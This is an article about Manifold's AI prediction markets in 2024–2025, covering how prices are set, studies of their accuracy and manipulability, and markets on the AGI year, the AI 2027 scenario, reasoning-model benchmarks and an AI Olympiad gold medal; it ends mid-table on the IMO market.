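# Manifold's AI prediction markets, 2024 to 2025

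## How Manifold works, and the dispute over what its AI prices are worth

Manifold is a prediction market website where people bet a play currency on questions that other users write. Each question has a price between 0% and 100%. Bets on YES raise the price and bets on NO lower it, and readers treat the price as the crowd's estimate of the event's probability. James Grugett, Stephen Grugett and Austin Chen founded the company in 2021. Manifold wrote on an early About page that they had, between them, worked at firms such as Google and the trading company Susquehanna.

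On earlier prediction markets, a small team of moderators picked the questions. In *Create a prediction market in two minutes on Manifold*, James Grugett described letting anyone pick them and predicted that play money would prove "just as fun and predictive". Stephen Grugett wrote on Product Hunt's *Manifold Markets* page that the idea of user-created markets dated to December 2021.

Artificial intelligence became one of the site's largest subjects. In 2024 and 2025, users bet on what year AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI about as capable as people across most mental work) would arrive, when particular models would be released and how they would score on tests, and whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Many of these questions have few other public probabilities, so it matters whether Manifold's are accurate.

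### Mana, questions and resolution

Manifold's currency is mana, written Ṁ. Under Manifold's current rules, new users get Ṁ1,000 free and can buy more, but they cannot exchange it for cash. People bet for rank, for the fun of being right and, until 2024, for charity. At the old rate, Ṁ100 became a $1 donation, and *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) reports that users had given $316,000 this way by May 2024. When the company announced in April 2024 that it would cut the rate tenfold, donations to the most popular charity rose more than a hundredfold within a week, so traders did care what their mana could buy. From September 2024 to March 2025, Manifold also had a second currency that users could redeem for dollars.

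A market's creator writes the resolution criteria (the rules for settling it), sets a closing date and later decides the outcome. Creators may use their own judgment, and moderators overturn their decisions only in exceptional cases. A creator can also resolve a yes/no market to a percentage, which splits the payout. Only moderators and staff can cancel a market and return the stakes.

### How a bet sets the price

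A YES share pays Ṁ1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not; a NO share does the reverse. Traders mostly buy from an automated market maker, a program that holds a pool of both kinds of share. The creator's fee fills the pool at the start. If the pool holds *y* YES shares and *n* NO shares, every trade must leave this quantity unchanged:

$$y^{p}\,n^{1-p}$$

and the price of the next small slice of YES is

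$$\text{price}=\frac{pn}{pn+(1-p)y}$$

The number *p* lets a market open at a price other than 50%, because the price equals *p* when there are equal numbers of YES and NO shares. Rasooly and Rozzi give this rule, and Manifold's *Guide to Market Types*, an older company document, describes it in words as keeping a weighted geometric mean constant. *Manifold should do anything other than throwing away excess shares*, a proposal posted on the site in October 2025, treats the rule as still in force for yes/no markets, but with *p* changing when someone adds mana to the pool.

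Suppose a trader bets Ṁ50 on YES in a market with *p* = 0.5, no fees, and a pool of 100 YES and 100 NO shares. The program turns the Ṁ50 into 50 shares of each kind and adds them to the pool, which then holds 150 of each. When *p* = 0.5, the rule keeps the product of the two numbers constant, in this case at 10,000. The pool therefore keeps 10,000/150, or about 67, YES shares, and the trader gets the other 83. The price of YES is now 150/(150 + 67), or about 69%.

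One person's Ṁ50 bet has moved the forecast by 19 points, from 50% to 69%. In a pool ten times as large, the same bet would have moved it to a little over 52%. A price of 69% can therefore come from a hundred traders or from one, and a reader has to check the size of the pool and the number of traders to tell which.

Limit orders make prices somewhat harder to move. A trader who thinks an event has at most a 30% chance can leave a standing order to buy NO at 30%. An order of Ṁ280 covers 400 shares, and anyone who wants to push the price past 30% must first spend Ṁ120 filling it.

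Other traders also correct mistakes, though less completely than the theory suggests. Between December 2023 and April 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi placed bets in a sample of 817 Manifold markets, many of them about AI, randomly pushing the price up five points, pushing it down five points or leaving it alone. The bets carried no information. The gap between the raised and lowered groups was 10 points at first, about 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after thirty days and 5.6 after sixty. Within a week, prices moved 33% of the way back in markets with an above-median number of traders and 17% in the others. Every market in the sample had at least ten traders and cost no more than Ṁ200 to move, then equivalent to a two-dollar donation. Rasooly and Rozzi left out questions running past 2025, which they suspected might be easier to manipulate.

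Prices on distant questions can also stay wrong because traders gain little by correcting them. Suppose a trader is certain that something will not happen by 2030 and finds the market at 5%. Buying NO costs about Ṁ95 for a payout of Ṁ100 in 2030. That is a gain of about 5% over several years, with the mana tied up unless the trader sells early, so a sensible trader may leave the price alone. To address this, Manifold lends traders mana against their open positions and takes it back when they sell or the market resolves. It stopped lending in 2024, after borrowing had left some traders with negative balances. It has since resumed, with a free daily loan of 1% to 3% of a position's value and larger loans at interest for paying members.

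### Two measures of accuracy

Calibration measures how closely forecast probabilities match how often events happen. In a well-calibrated market, about 70% of questions priced near 70% resolve YES. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 for YES and 0 for NO. A price of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and forecasting 50% on every question scores 0.25.

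Good calibration alone is weak evidence that forecasts are useful. Expertium (2026) found in *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* that about 36% of Manifold's yes/no markets resolve YES. A forecaster who answered 36% to every question would be perfectly calibrated and have a Brier score of 0.23, but the forecasts wouldn't show which questions were more likely to resolve YES.

Readers can also use the Brier score to judge how much the manipulation experiment matters. If the right price is 50% and a stray bet leaves it at 53%, the expected score worsens by about 0.001. The same three-point error matters much more to someone trying to tell a 2% risk from a 5% one.

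### Manifold's case

During the cash period, the company told visitors, on pages such as Manifold's *Which one is the most accurate prediction market?*, that its forecasts were on average within 4 percentage points of the true probability. Nobody can observe the true probability of a single event, so the claim must refer to groups of questions with similar prices. To check it, according to Manifold's *Calibration* page, the company's software samples 2% of past trades every hour on resolved yes/no questions with 15 or more traders, groups the trades by price, and counts how often each group's markets resolved YES. The page gives a Brier score of 0.174. The method gives busy markets more weight and excludes the smallest. Manifold argues that the method may understate accuracy, because other traders usually correct a badly wrong bet at once.

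One argument for trusting Manifold's prices is that anyone who knows better than the price can profit by correcting it. On AI, the company can add that such people already use the site. Stephen Grugett told Manifold's investors in March 2025 that a significant fraction of active users came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and trading firms such as Jane Street, and that the company meant to become the leading platform for AI forecasting. A Manifold employee also defended the site's coverage, telling a critic in 2024 that it had more than 1,000 questions on AI safety alone and that providing decent forecasts on all of them was a service to the world.

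### The critic's case

That critic was Robin, who wrote *Manifold Markets isn't very good* (2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. Robin had bet on Manifold for about 400 days in a row and valued it as "a weird form of social media", but objected to treating it as more than that.

In theory, people who forecast well should accumulate mana, so that their opinions carry more weight. Robin listed ways to accumulate mana without forecasting. Markets often stay open after the answer is public, which rewards whoever reads the news first. Users can bet that they will complete a task they set themselves, then complete it. They could also gamble on credit, abandon the account if the bets went badly, and start again with another. Several of the site's all-time highest earners turned out to have used puppet accounts.

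Robin also cited Brier scores, which are lower for more accurate forecasts. Metaculus, a forecasting site that pools users' stated probabilities without betting, had reported a score of 0.111 against Manifold's 0.168, though on different questions. Manifold had also done worse than a plain average of the same number of contestants' forecasts in a yearly contest run by the blog Astral Codex Ten. The employee replied that Manifold had placed in the top 1% the year before, and that its Brier score includes questions about users' private lives, which are hard to predict.

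Some of the complaints soon became outdated. A frequent trader pointed out under the post that the 2024 reforms had ended loans, and with them the negative balances that gave users a reason to abandon their accounts. Robin replied that a user could still open a second account and transfer its starting mana to the first. Another complaint concerned inside knowledge. Manifold's account treats an OpenAI employee who bets on an OpenAI release as an expert, whereas Robin considers this insider trading. Robin conceded, however, that insider trading arguably makes prices more accurate, even if the reward is unfair.

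### What outsiders have measured

Sites can be compared fairly only on questions they share. *Predictive performance on Metaculus vs Manifold Markets*, an early comparison by a Metaculus employee, used 64 questions that a bot had copied from Metaculus to Manifold. Metaculus scored 0.084 and Manifold 0.107 (lower is better), and Metaculus was ahead on 48 of the 64. The questions were not a random sample, many concerned Ukraine, and Metaculus had far more forecasters on them. *Calibration City*, a larger project by wasabipesto, had matched 931 markets across Manifold, Metaculus and the real-money sites Kalshi and Polymarket by 2025. Kalshi led by a few percent, though no site won on all topics. Austin Chen said he was "slightly peeved" at how low Manifold ranked.

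Unlike those two comparisons, Expertium's separates AI markets from the rest. It uses a skill score, where 1 means perfect foresight and 0 means no better than always predicting the share of markets in that topic that resolved YES.

| Topic tag | Markets | Resolved YES | Skill 3 days after opening | Skill at midpoint | Skill 3 days before resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chatgpt | 333 | 37% | 0.305 | 0.403 | 0.671 |
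| openai | 1,314 | 34% | 0.230 | 0.402 | 0.683 |
| ai | 4,215 | 32% | 0.165 | 0.312 | 0.637 |
| technical-ai-timelines | 962 | 37% | 0.156 | 0.295 | 0.631 |
| ai-safety | 464 | 24% | 0.109 | 0.275 | 0.656 |
| us-politics | 6,146 | 36% | 0.253 | 0.382 | 0.671 |
| sports-default | 3,412 | 41% | 0.169 | 0.287 | 0.517 |

By this measure, AI is an ordinary Manifold subject, somewhat harder to predict than American politics at the start and about as predictable as sport. The Brier score for general AI markets improved from roughly 0.18 three days after opening to 0.08 three days before resolution. Expertium also found that early prices across the site were about 8 points too high on average, a bias that shrank to 1 point near the end. The company's "within 4 points" figure therefore depends a good deal on when prices are measured. Some of the early excess probably comes from 6,082 markets on New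 Year's resolutions, which people mostly failed to keep.

These figures are rough. A commenter objected that Expertium had excluded short-lived and little-traded markets based on facts nobody knew when the early prices formed, and Expertium agreed to withdraw the post to fix it. The benchmark also relies partly on hindsight, since no trader knew in advance that 32% of AI markets would resolve YES.

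### Where the two views part

The widest disagreement is over long-range questions. Expertium found that for markets resolving a year out, the price a few days after opening held essentially no information beyond the base rate. Even that sample can include few of the longest markets, because a market on whether something will happen before 2030 can usually settle by 2026 only if it has happened. Ryan Kidd, who helped fund wasabipesto's project, worried that a good record on short, closed markets might not carry over to long-range AI questions, and wasabipesto agreed. Robin went further, saying that on some markets about human extinction from AI, a few very rich accounts had fixed the price where they wanted it, at a near-certain loss to themselves. Ordinary traders have little reason to trade against them, since nobody could collect on a YES.

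Manifold's prices are easier to trust on questions that resolve soon and have a checkable answer, but the creator of each question judges the outcome. Robin complained that a small clarification by the creator could move a price a lot. In that case, traders are forecasting how the creator will interpret the question's wording as much as the event itself. The trader who replied to the post estimated that about 1 in 20 big questions have trouble over their criteria.

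A dollar prize might attract professionals and give them a reason to correct stale prices. Robin doubted it, and expected traders with cash at stake to stop sharing what they know in the comments. The two comparisons so far fit neither view. Kalshi, which uses real money, came out slightly ahead in one, and Metaculus, which has no betting, won the other. Rasooly and Rozzi agree with older research in which a motivated and knowledgeable crowd mattered more than the currency. Manifold's own traders were unsure. A student writing a thesis opened a Manifold market on whether Polymarket would prove more accurate on matched questions by a statistically significant margin, and in about April 2025 the price was about 44%.

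## Markets on the year of AGI and on the AI 2027 scenario

Manifold's AI page has a large countdown clock to AGI. Its date comes from Manifold's *AGI When?*, a market in which about 1,100 people have bet on the year AGI will arrive. They buy shares in individual years up to 2049, and the site uses the prices to calculate an expected year. Between autumn 2024 and March 2026, the expected year went from 2032 to 2031, then to 2034 and 2036. Some of this movement reflected falling confidence in fast AI progress, but a few traders with modest sums could have produced much of it.

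### What counts as AGI

The market resolves to the year in which an AI exists that can pass a "high quality, adversarial Turing test". In a Turing test, judges hold typed conversations with computers and with people and try to tell them apart. "Adversarial" means that the judges do their best to unmask the computer and the people do their best to come across as human. The creator referred traders to a Metaculus question and to a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor on whether an AI will pass by the end of 2029. Traders take the test to require judges who are experts in AI, human participants with science PhDs, and interviews of at least two hours. The criteria are still officially a draft.

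The market resolves to 2049, its last option, if no AI has qualified by the end of 2048. That option therefore also covers later years and the possibility that AGI never arrives.

### How the expected year moved

| Date | Expected year | Total traded since opening |
|---|---|---|
| About autumn 2024 | 2032 | Ṁ650,000 |
| April 2025 | 2031 | Ṁ970,000 |
| About May 2025 | 2034 | Ṁ980,000 |
| March 2026 | 2036 | Ṁ1.1 million |

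In autumn 2024, traders on Manifold argued about o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model (a model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers). One believed that "long thinking" would be very powerful. Another replied that length alone wouldn't solve the problem, because the thinking was still misguided and erratic. A third said that if GPT-5 didn't feel like a leap, they would push their own timeline back a couple of years.

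The expected year of AGI then fell well below 2031 for a while. In about February 2025, a trader asked why it had just risen from 2027 to 2029. Another wondered whether Grok 3, which Elon Musk's xAI was about to release, would be "bullish or bearish". By about March, the expected year was near 2030.

In April, traders discussed a new study in which people chatted for five minutes with a human and an AI. Participants picked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model prompted to act human, as the real person 73% of the time. One trader thought this was strong evidence that an AI could pass the full test very soon, and put Ṁ150 on 2025. Another, who had taken part online, was unimpressed by the judges, since people who can't tell the two apart can be right half the time by guessing. The criticism is fair, because judges who are wrong 73% of the time have noticed some difference and misread it, and an AI expert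 with two hours might read it correctly. The expected year moved later over the following weeks.

### Why the headline is misleading

Around this time one trader added up the prices for 2025 through 2029, got 62%, and asked how that could be right when the headline on Manifold was 2031. If AGI has a 62% chance of arriving by the end of 2029, then the median, the year by which it is as likely as not to have arrived, is 2029 or earlier. A second trader explained that the headline is a mean, which the site calculates by multiplying each year by its probability and adding up the results. The confusion was understandable, because the market's description presents the question as a way to find the community's median.

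A mean is sensitive to how late the late years are, and a median isn't. Suppose the 62% averages 2027.5 and the other 38% averages 2037:

$$0.62 \times 2027.5 + 0.38 \times 2037 \approx 2031$$

Now move only the late group, to an average of 2045:

$$0.62 \times 2027.5 + 0.38 \times 2045 \approx 2034$$

The headline is three years later, although nobody has changed their mind about the chance of AGI by 2029.

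Betting on the last option, 2049, could have a similar effect by itself. When the headline was 2031, the second trader put the price of 2049 at roughly 3%. The prices of all the years must add up to 100%, so buying one year lowers the others. If a trader had bought 2049 up to about 19% and the other years had shrunk in proportion, the headline would have moved to 2034. The median would have stayed the same, because the years through 2029 would still have held about 52%.

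### Opinion or thin trading

The trading volume suggests that something like this happened in spring 2025. Between autumn 2024 and April 2025, people traded about Ṁ320,000 in the market, and the expected year had a net change of one year. In the next few weeks, they traded about Ṁ10,000 (rounding allows up to Ṁ20,000), and the expected year moved by three years. One of the few traders who gave a reason for betting on later years in those weeks staked Ṁ23 and cited an advertisement for Microsoft's Copilot, which the trader thought showed that the company still couldn't think of a use for generative AI.

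Traders had complained about this weakness before. In 2024, a commenter noticed that the year 2043 was priced at three times as much as 2042 or 2044, which makes no sense as a forecast, and saw it jump to 13% while writing the comment. The commenter also warned that a single trader could swing the expected year if nobody was waiting to trade against them. Later readings support this warning. Two readings of the page stored on the same day in March 2026, with the same comments, gave 2036 on one copy of Manifold and 2038 on the other. At another time, probably before February 2026, the headline year on Manifold was 2046. No option is later than 2049, so a mean of 2046 would leave at most about a quarter of the probability for the years through 2035. None of the comments mention a collapse that large, and it is more likely that someone had pushed up the late years and nobody had yet reversed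 it.

A separate set of markets gives a better view of the median. Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* is one of a series of markets on the same question, each for a different year. In April 2025 the prices were 5% for AGI before 2026, 19% before 2027, 34% before 2028, 52% before 2029 and 65% before 2030, rising slowly to 90% before 2048. The median was therefore close to the end of 2028. If the last 10% is treated as 2049, the formula from *AGI When?* gives a mean of about 2032 for the same prices, more than three years later than the median.

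Liquidity was also thin in parts of this series. "Before 2039" was one percentage point lower than "before 2038", which cannot be right, since anything that happens before 2038 also happens before 2039. Even on the busy 2026 market, with Ṁ230,000 traded in total, one trader had lowered the probability from 10% to 5% with a single bet of Ṁ4,000.

Near the end of 2025, Rocket Drew wrote in The Information, a technology news site, that Manifold's traders thought it "a coin flip whether AGI will arise before or after 2036", which would make 2036 their median. Drew didn't name a market in that sentence, but the headline figure of *AGI When?* was also 2036 a few months later, and Drew may well have mistaken that market's mean for its median. If so, the date at which traders saw even odds was probably some years earlier. But the median may really have moved that far, because the market probability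 of AGI before 2028 had dropped from 34% in April to 14% in November.

### Metaculus at the same dates

Manifold's headline date is a mean and Metaculus' is a median, so the two can't be compared directly. In about March 2025 a Manifold trader wrote that the old gap between the sites had closed, with both now at 2030, but this compared a mean with a median. In February, forecasters on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of April 2030. They put a quarter of the probability before October 2026 and a quarter after April 2038. They also gave a 1.7% chance to dates after 2199, which alone would move a mean almost three years past the median.

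The median in Manifold's series was more than a year earlier than Metaculus's that spring. The difference in definitions could account for this. The Metaculus question requires a single system to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test and also to assemble a model Ferrari from human-readable instructions, average 90% on a broad exam of academic subjects, and solve 90% of interview-level coding problems on the first try. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copied these criteria, which should have allowed a direct comparison, but only 23 people had traded it. Its expected year was 2036.04 in April 2025 and 2036.38 a year later, still with 23 traders and Ṁ12,000 in volume.

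Over the rest of 2025, forecasters on both sites moved their estimates later. *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?*, an AI safety FAQ, gives the Metaculus median as 2033 in July. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, puts it at July 2031 at the start of 2025 and November 2033 a year later. The Metaculus median therefore also dipped in early 2025, around the time Manifold's expected year reached 2027. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, attributes the dip to excitement about o1 and its successor o3. Wiblin argues that the trend reversed because training on maths and code had not made models much better at messier jobs such as booking a flight, and because much of the improvement had come from letting models think for longer, which costs too much to keep increasing at the same rate.

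This makes it likely that some of Manifold's move reflected a real change in opinion, at least over the whole year. It doesn't explain a three-year shift in a few weeks on Ṁ10,000 of trading.

How a question defines general AI can matter more than any of these shifts. At the end of October 2025, the Metaculus median for general AI was June 2033, while the estimate that same day for a less demanding question, Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), was October 2027.

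### Would an honest AI fail the test?

Several traders thought that *AGI When?* used the wrong definition. "A well-behaved AGI would be easy to detect," one wrote in 2024, because companies train their models to be truthful and polite, and a truthful AI admits to being one. In early 2026 another trader sold Ṁ163 of shares for a similar reason. On this view, the market can resolve only after somebody builds a deceptive AI and somebody else tests it, and both could happen years after AGI. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) had the same problem with its own AGI forecast. It noted that judges might still be able to identify an AI long after it had become highly capable and economically valuable, and asked its forecasters to follow the spirit of the definition.

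The GPT-4.5 study weakens the part about deception. OpenAI hadn't built GPT-4.5 to deceive judges, but the model needed only a prompt from the researchers to act human well enough for five minutes. A moderator who trades as dreev suggested getting round the rest of the problem by asking the human participants to play AI versions of themselves, so that everyone claims to be an AI and the judges have to look for missing abilities. Editors could also tidy the humans' typing and add delays. Another trader, Primer, replied that nobody would ever run such an elaborate test.

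Manifold could resolve the market without anyone holding a test, because the criteria require only an AI "capable of passing" one, though traders would then be betting on Manifold's judgment. Traders thought that the organizers of the Kurzweil–Kapor bet were committed to holding a test in 2029, and that Kurzweil or Kapor might concede before then.

The market is still meaningful despite this objection, but its forecast is biased towards later years. A trader who is sure AGI will arrive in 2029 but thinks nobody will confirm it until 2031 should buy 2031. The expected year therefore includes whatever delay traders expect between AGI and its recognition. Some of the drift to 2036 may reflect growing doubt about the test, which would look the same in the prices as doubt about AI.

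### The markets that lost their creator

RemNi, who created the year-by-year series, defined AGI as a system able to perform any intellectual task a human can, including the ability to "learn quickly, and learn from experience". The series did not use the Turing test. RemNi deleted the account in about March 2025, which left more than twenty open markets without the person responsible for resolving them.

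Dreev proposed settling the markets by the criteria of *AGI When?*. Many traders objected. One had put money into the series because it didn't depend on a Turing test, and others called the test irrelevant to AGI. Cancelling the markets was also a problem because it would take back profits people had already made. Dreev disclosed having bet heavily on NO, and Primer suggested that moderators without a stake should decide. In notes posted on Manifold, dreev conceded that most traders wouldn't like the Turing version and offered a different market as a model.

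dreev created the Manifold market *In what specific year will we hit AGI?*. Its definition of AGI centres on the "drop-in remote worker", a term dreev took from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, for an AI that an employer could use in place of someone working from home. In an earlier version on Manifold, an AI also had to pass a long Turing test. Primer objected that this made dishonesty a condition of being AGI, and after more argument dreev changed the rule so that passing was neither necessary nor sufficient. In the description, dreev asked people in capitals not to trade until the definition was finished. About 40 people had traded anyway by spring 2025, for a total of Ṁ7,218.

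On November 2, 2025, a moderator made this small market the baseline for the orphaned series. Under the rule, posted on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2028?* and its sister markets, each market in the series resolves NO if the baseline has resolved NO for that market's year and every earlier year. If the baseline resolves YES, "we dig into the nitty gritty".

The arrangement works well as long as AGI clearly hasn't arrived. It will become difficult at the first plausible YES, when people who bought shares under RemNi's definition will find out how much of that definition still applies. One trader had already argued that an AI remote worker could do its job without learning from experience, and so without being AGI as RemNi meant it. The price for AGI before 2028 fell from 34% to 14%, and the new rule may explain part of the fall, since the 14% price dates from after the change. A later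 reading on Manifold was 15%.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, published with several co-authors on April 3, 2025. In it, AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and improve one another so rapidly that they set off an "intelligence explosion". According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median forecast had already moved from 2027 to 2028 before publication, but the scenario kept 2027 because it was still the single most likely year.

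Manifold users split the scenario into pieces they could bet on sooner. Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* covers five of them:

| Prediction | About autumn 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading US AI company takes in $45 billion in 2026 | 70% | 70% |
| Mainstream opinion accepts AI as the next big thing | 67% | 62% |
| AIs can do everything a computer science degree teaches | 45% | 48% |
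| Public model trained with 10²⁷ operations by end of 2025 | 57% | 28% |
| Chinese Communist Party nationalizes AI research | 13% | 9% |

The creator's clarifications changed what some of these prices mean. When a trader asked why the computer science prediction was not already true, the creator replied that it would need an established consensus that AI can fully replace a junior software engineer, a much higher bar than knowing what a degree teaches. For the revenue prediction, the creator chose to count the total for the calendar year rather than the annual rate reached by December. A company whose annual rate rose steadily from $25 billion to $45 billion during 2026 would take in only about $35 billion, and the prediction would fail.

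The only large move was in the prediction that a model would be trained with 10²⁷ operations, roughly fifty times as many as GPT-4, by December 31, 2025. People were still trading this option on Manifold at 28% in March 2026, while the creator collected evidence. AI companies seldom publish how much computation they use in training, so traders were betting on what the creator would find and accept.

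All of these probabilities came from a small number of traders. The market had 44 traders and Ṁ3,107 in volume in autumn 2025, and 61 traders and Ṁ5,600 by March. The probability of the shift in mainstream opinion fell from 65% in February to 62% in March, while the number of traders rose from 60 to 61 and the rounded volume stayed the same.

The creator of a second Manifold market resolved it YES, but the result is weak evidence that the scenario predicted well. The market required two of three milestones that the scenario had placed in mid-to-late 2025: AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks, top agents costing over $100 a month, and construction of data centers for far larger models. The main evidence for the first was Operator, an agent that OpenAI launched in January 2025, and for the third it was Stargate, the $500 billion data center project announced the same month. Both came before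 the scenario was published in April, so by the creator's reasoning, the conditions for a YES were met before anyone could bet on the market.

The third market, *2025 SOTA LLM releases cause Kokotajlo to increase AGI timeline estimate?* (2025), would resolve YES if Kokotajlo said publicly that models released after April 3 had lengthened his timeline to AGI. In about April 2025 its price was 41%, with 10 traders and Ṁ103 in volume. In November, replying to a post about a new OpenAI coding model, he wrote that the authors' timelines had been longer than 2027 at publication and were now "a bit longer still". A trader thought this met the criteria, and by December the price was 90%.

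The 90% price looks high because the market could resolve YES only if Kokotajlo attributed a longer timeline to the new models. Wiblin attributes a delay of one to two years in the authors' forecast to a correction in their calculations, which had left out how much harder AI research becomes as the easy discoveries run out. The November remark didn't clearly give a cause. Someone who thought 90% was too high could have bet against it, but by December only 20 people had traded in the market, for a total of Ṁ578, a little over half of what Manifold gives each new user.

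## Markets on o1, o3, DeepSeek R1, GPT-5 and the Olympiad gold medal

Nobody can yet say whether 34% was a good estimate of the chance of AGI before 2028. Markets with a deadline in 2024 or 2025 are easier to judge because their outcomes are known.

### o1 and o3

OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 and o3, a stronger reasoning model, on December 20. The most relevant market seemed to be Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, which had a deadline of the end of 2025. After the o1 announcement, one trader bought Ṁ1,000 of YES, reasoning that a model with enough time to think might not need special training in mathematics. But the price stayed near 70%, about where it had been in July, when Google DeepMind's systems reached silver. After o3 it rose to 82% and then 85%, which a trader called "a pretty crazy vibeshift compared to a year ago". By February 2025, it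 was at 91%.

Prices on ARC-AGI fell instead. ARC-AGI is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples, and its organizers offer a grand prize for solving 85% of a private set. On December 16, four days before o3 was announced, the price on Manifold's *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?* was 49%, with 202 traders and Ṁ370,000 in volume. Then o3 scored 87.5%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. Six months later, a list of related questions on Manifold showed what appears to be the same market, under a slightly different title, at 20%.

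The fall makes sense given the prize rules, which require a solution to be efficient and open-source. OpenAI's o3 was neither. Anyone who read the market as a forecast of when AI would solve ARC-AGI would have concluded in mid-2025 that progress had stalled.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had made a version that allowed closed models but capped running costs at roughly $10,000. One trader bought YES for 2024 when o3's score came out, then sold Ṁ477 of it and admitted on Manifold's *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set* to "trading too fast before reading the fine print". Within the cost limit, o3 had reached only 83%. The 2024 option resolved NO, and by about mid-2025 the option for the end of 2025 was at 91%.

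FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred unpublished problems, many of which take a research mathematician hours or days. The best models before o3 solved under 2% of them, and OpenAI reported that o3 solved 25.2%. Three weeks before that announcement, Manifold's market *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?* was at 31%. In April 2026 it was at 35%, with sixteen fewer months to go, so traders had come to expect faster progress than the four-point rise suggests.

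The 31% wasn't much of a crowd forecast, though. Only 48 people had traded, for Ṁ14,000 in total, and one trader's standing order to buy Ṁ25,000 of YES at 30% made it expensive to push the price lower. Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2028?*, which had a deadline one year later, was busier, with 230 traders and a price of 58% in July 2025. Its creator had clarified on December 21, the day after o3 was announced, that models could use any amount of computation.

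Other creators did care about the cost. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* let traders bet on ranges of scores, the highest of which was 30% to 100%. By January 18, 2025, that range was trading at 89%, which gave little information about the likely score, and Manifold opened a new market with narrower ranges. The rules excluded any score that cost more to produce than paying a person to do equally well. A trader asked how the market would resolve if it closed immediately, with o3's score the best so far.

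Eli Lifland, a forecaster who helped run the survey on which the market was based, estimated o3's score for the market in the comments. He guessed that o3 spent $20 per problem to reach 8% and $10,000 to reach 25%, while people would cost $200 and $1,000 for the same scores. On a logarithmic scale, the two cost lines cross at about 16%, so o3's score would have counted as 16%. He then realized he had probably misread a remark about OpenAI's spending and cut his estimates for o3 to $7 and $1,200, which moved the crossing to about 24%. This revision shifted the answer from the 10–20% range to the 20–30% range without any new information about o3's ability. The market had only 13 traders, who bet in sweepcash, the currency redeemable for dollars.

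### DeepSeek R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that it presented as the equal of o1. During the same month the price of a Chinese model rivalling o3 fell from 20% to 2% on Manifold's *Will a Chinese AI developer announce a model rivaling o3 performance*. The market would resolve YES if a major Chinese developer announced a score at least equal to o3's on any one of six tests by the start of February. A trader compared R1's published scores with the targets:

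| Test | Needed for YES | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 71.7% | 49.2% |
| Codeforces (programming contest rating) | 2727 | 2029 |
| AIME 2024 (school mathematics contest) | 96.7% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 87.7% | 71.5% |
| FrontierMath | 25.2% | not reported |
| ARC-AGI, semi-private set | 87.5% | not reported |

R1 was at least 16 points short of o3 on every percentage score it reported. Before the release, a trader had thought DeepSeek might match o3 if it applied its reasoning methods to a stronger base model, but saw "a real time crunch". R1 was DeepSeek's attempt, and by January 31 anyone else had only two days left. The drop to 2% was therefore reasonable given the evidence, even while R1 was making DeepSeek famous. Manifold showed only 21 traders and Ṁ2,570 in volume.

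Traders remained doubtful about a harder version of the question for the rest of 2025. In mid-December, Manifold's *Will a Chinese-made AI beat o3's December score on Frontier Math* had 108 traders and traded at 15%. It required Epoch AI, the research group behind FrontierMath, to verify the score.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, created a market on whether DeepSeek would keep publishing its models' weights, the numbers that let anyone run a model on their own computers. The policy writer Dean Ball had predicted that the practice would last "12 months, max". The market, *DeepSeek open-source frontier model after 3/23/25?*, resolved YES on June 13, 2025, after DeepSeek published an updated R1. It had 25 traders and Ṁ9,500 in volume.

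The YES resolution doesn't show that Ball was wrong, because under Mowshowitz's criteria the first qualifying release after March 23 settled the market. DeepSeek made one about two months later, well within Ball's twelve months. Mowshowitz called this "quite the 'off by one' error" and opened another market with the dates moved back a year.

### The Olympiad: two forecasters and a market

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the world's leading mathematics contest for school students. Contestants get six problems, worth seven points each, in two sessions of four and a half hours. In November 2021 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, disagreed about how likely an AI was to win gold by 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano recorded his own probability as under 8% and Yudkowsky's as over 16%.

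Yudkowsky and Christiano bet reputation, measured in bits. A forecaster gains one bit over a rival by assigning twice the probability to the actual outcome. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit. If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit.

Manifold's Austin Chen opened a market on the question and posted it under Christiano's article. A reader soon bet the price down from 58% to 40% and called the bet a steal, though it would "lock up my money" for years. Even 40% was far above both forecasters' estimates and closer to what happened. This is only weak evidence in Manifold's favour, since one reader had just moved the price by 18 points.

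### From 77% to 38%

A user called jack later created a stricter market, Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*. An AI had to reach a gold-medal score on the 2025 problems, within the contestants' time limits and without the internet, and reliable publications had to report it by August 20. Its price fell by half in the months before the contest:

| Date in 2025 | Price | Traders | Total traded |
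|---|---|---|---|
| January 31 | 77% | 52 | Ṁ37,000 |
| Spring | 69% | 142 | Ṁ110,000 |
| May 24 | 51% | 206 | Ṁ150,000 |
| July 1 | 44% | 294 | Ṁ250,000 |
| July 9 | 38% | 318 | Ṁ280,000 |

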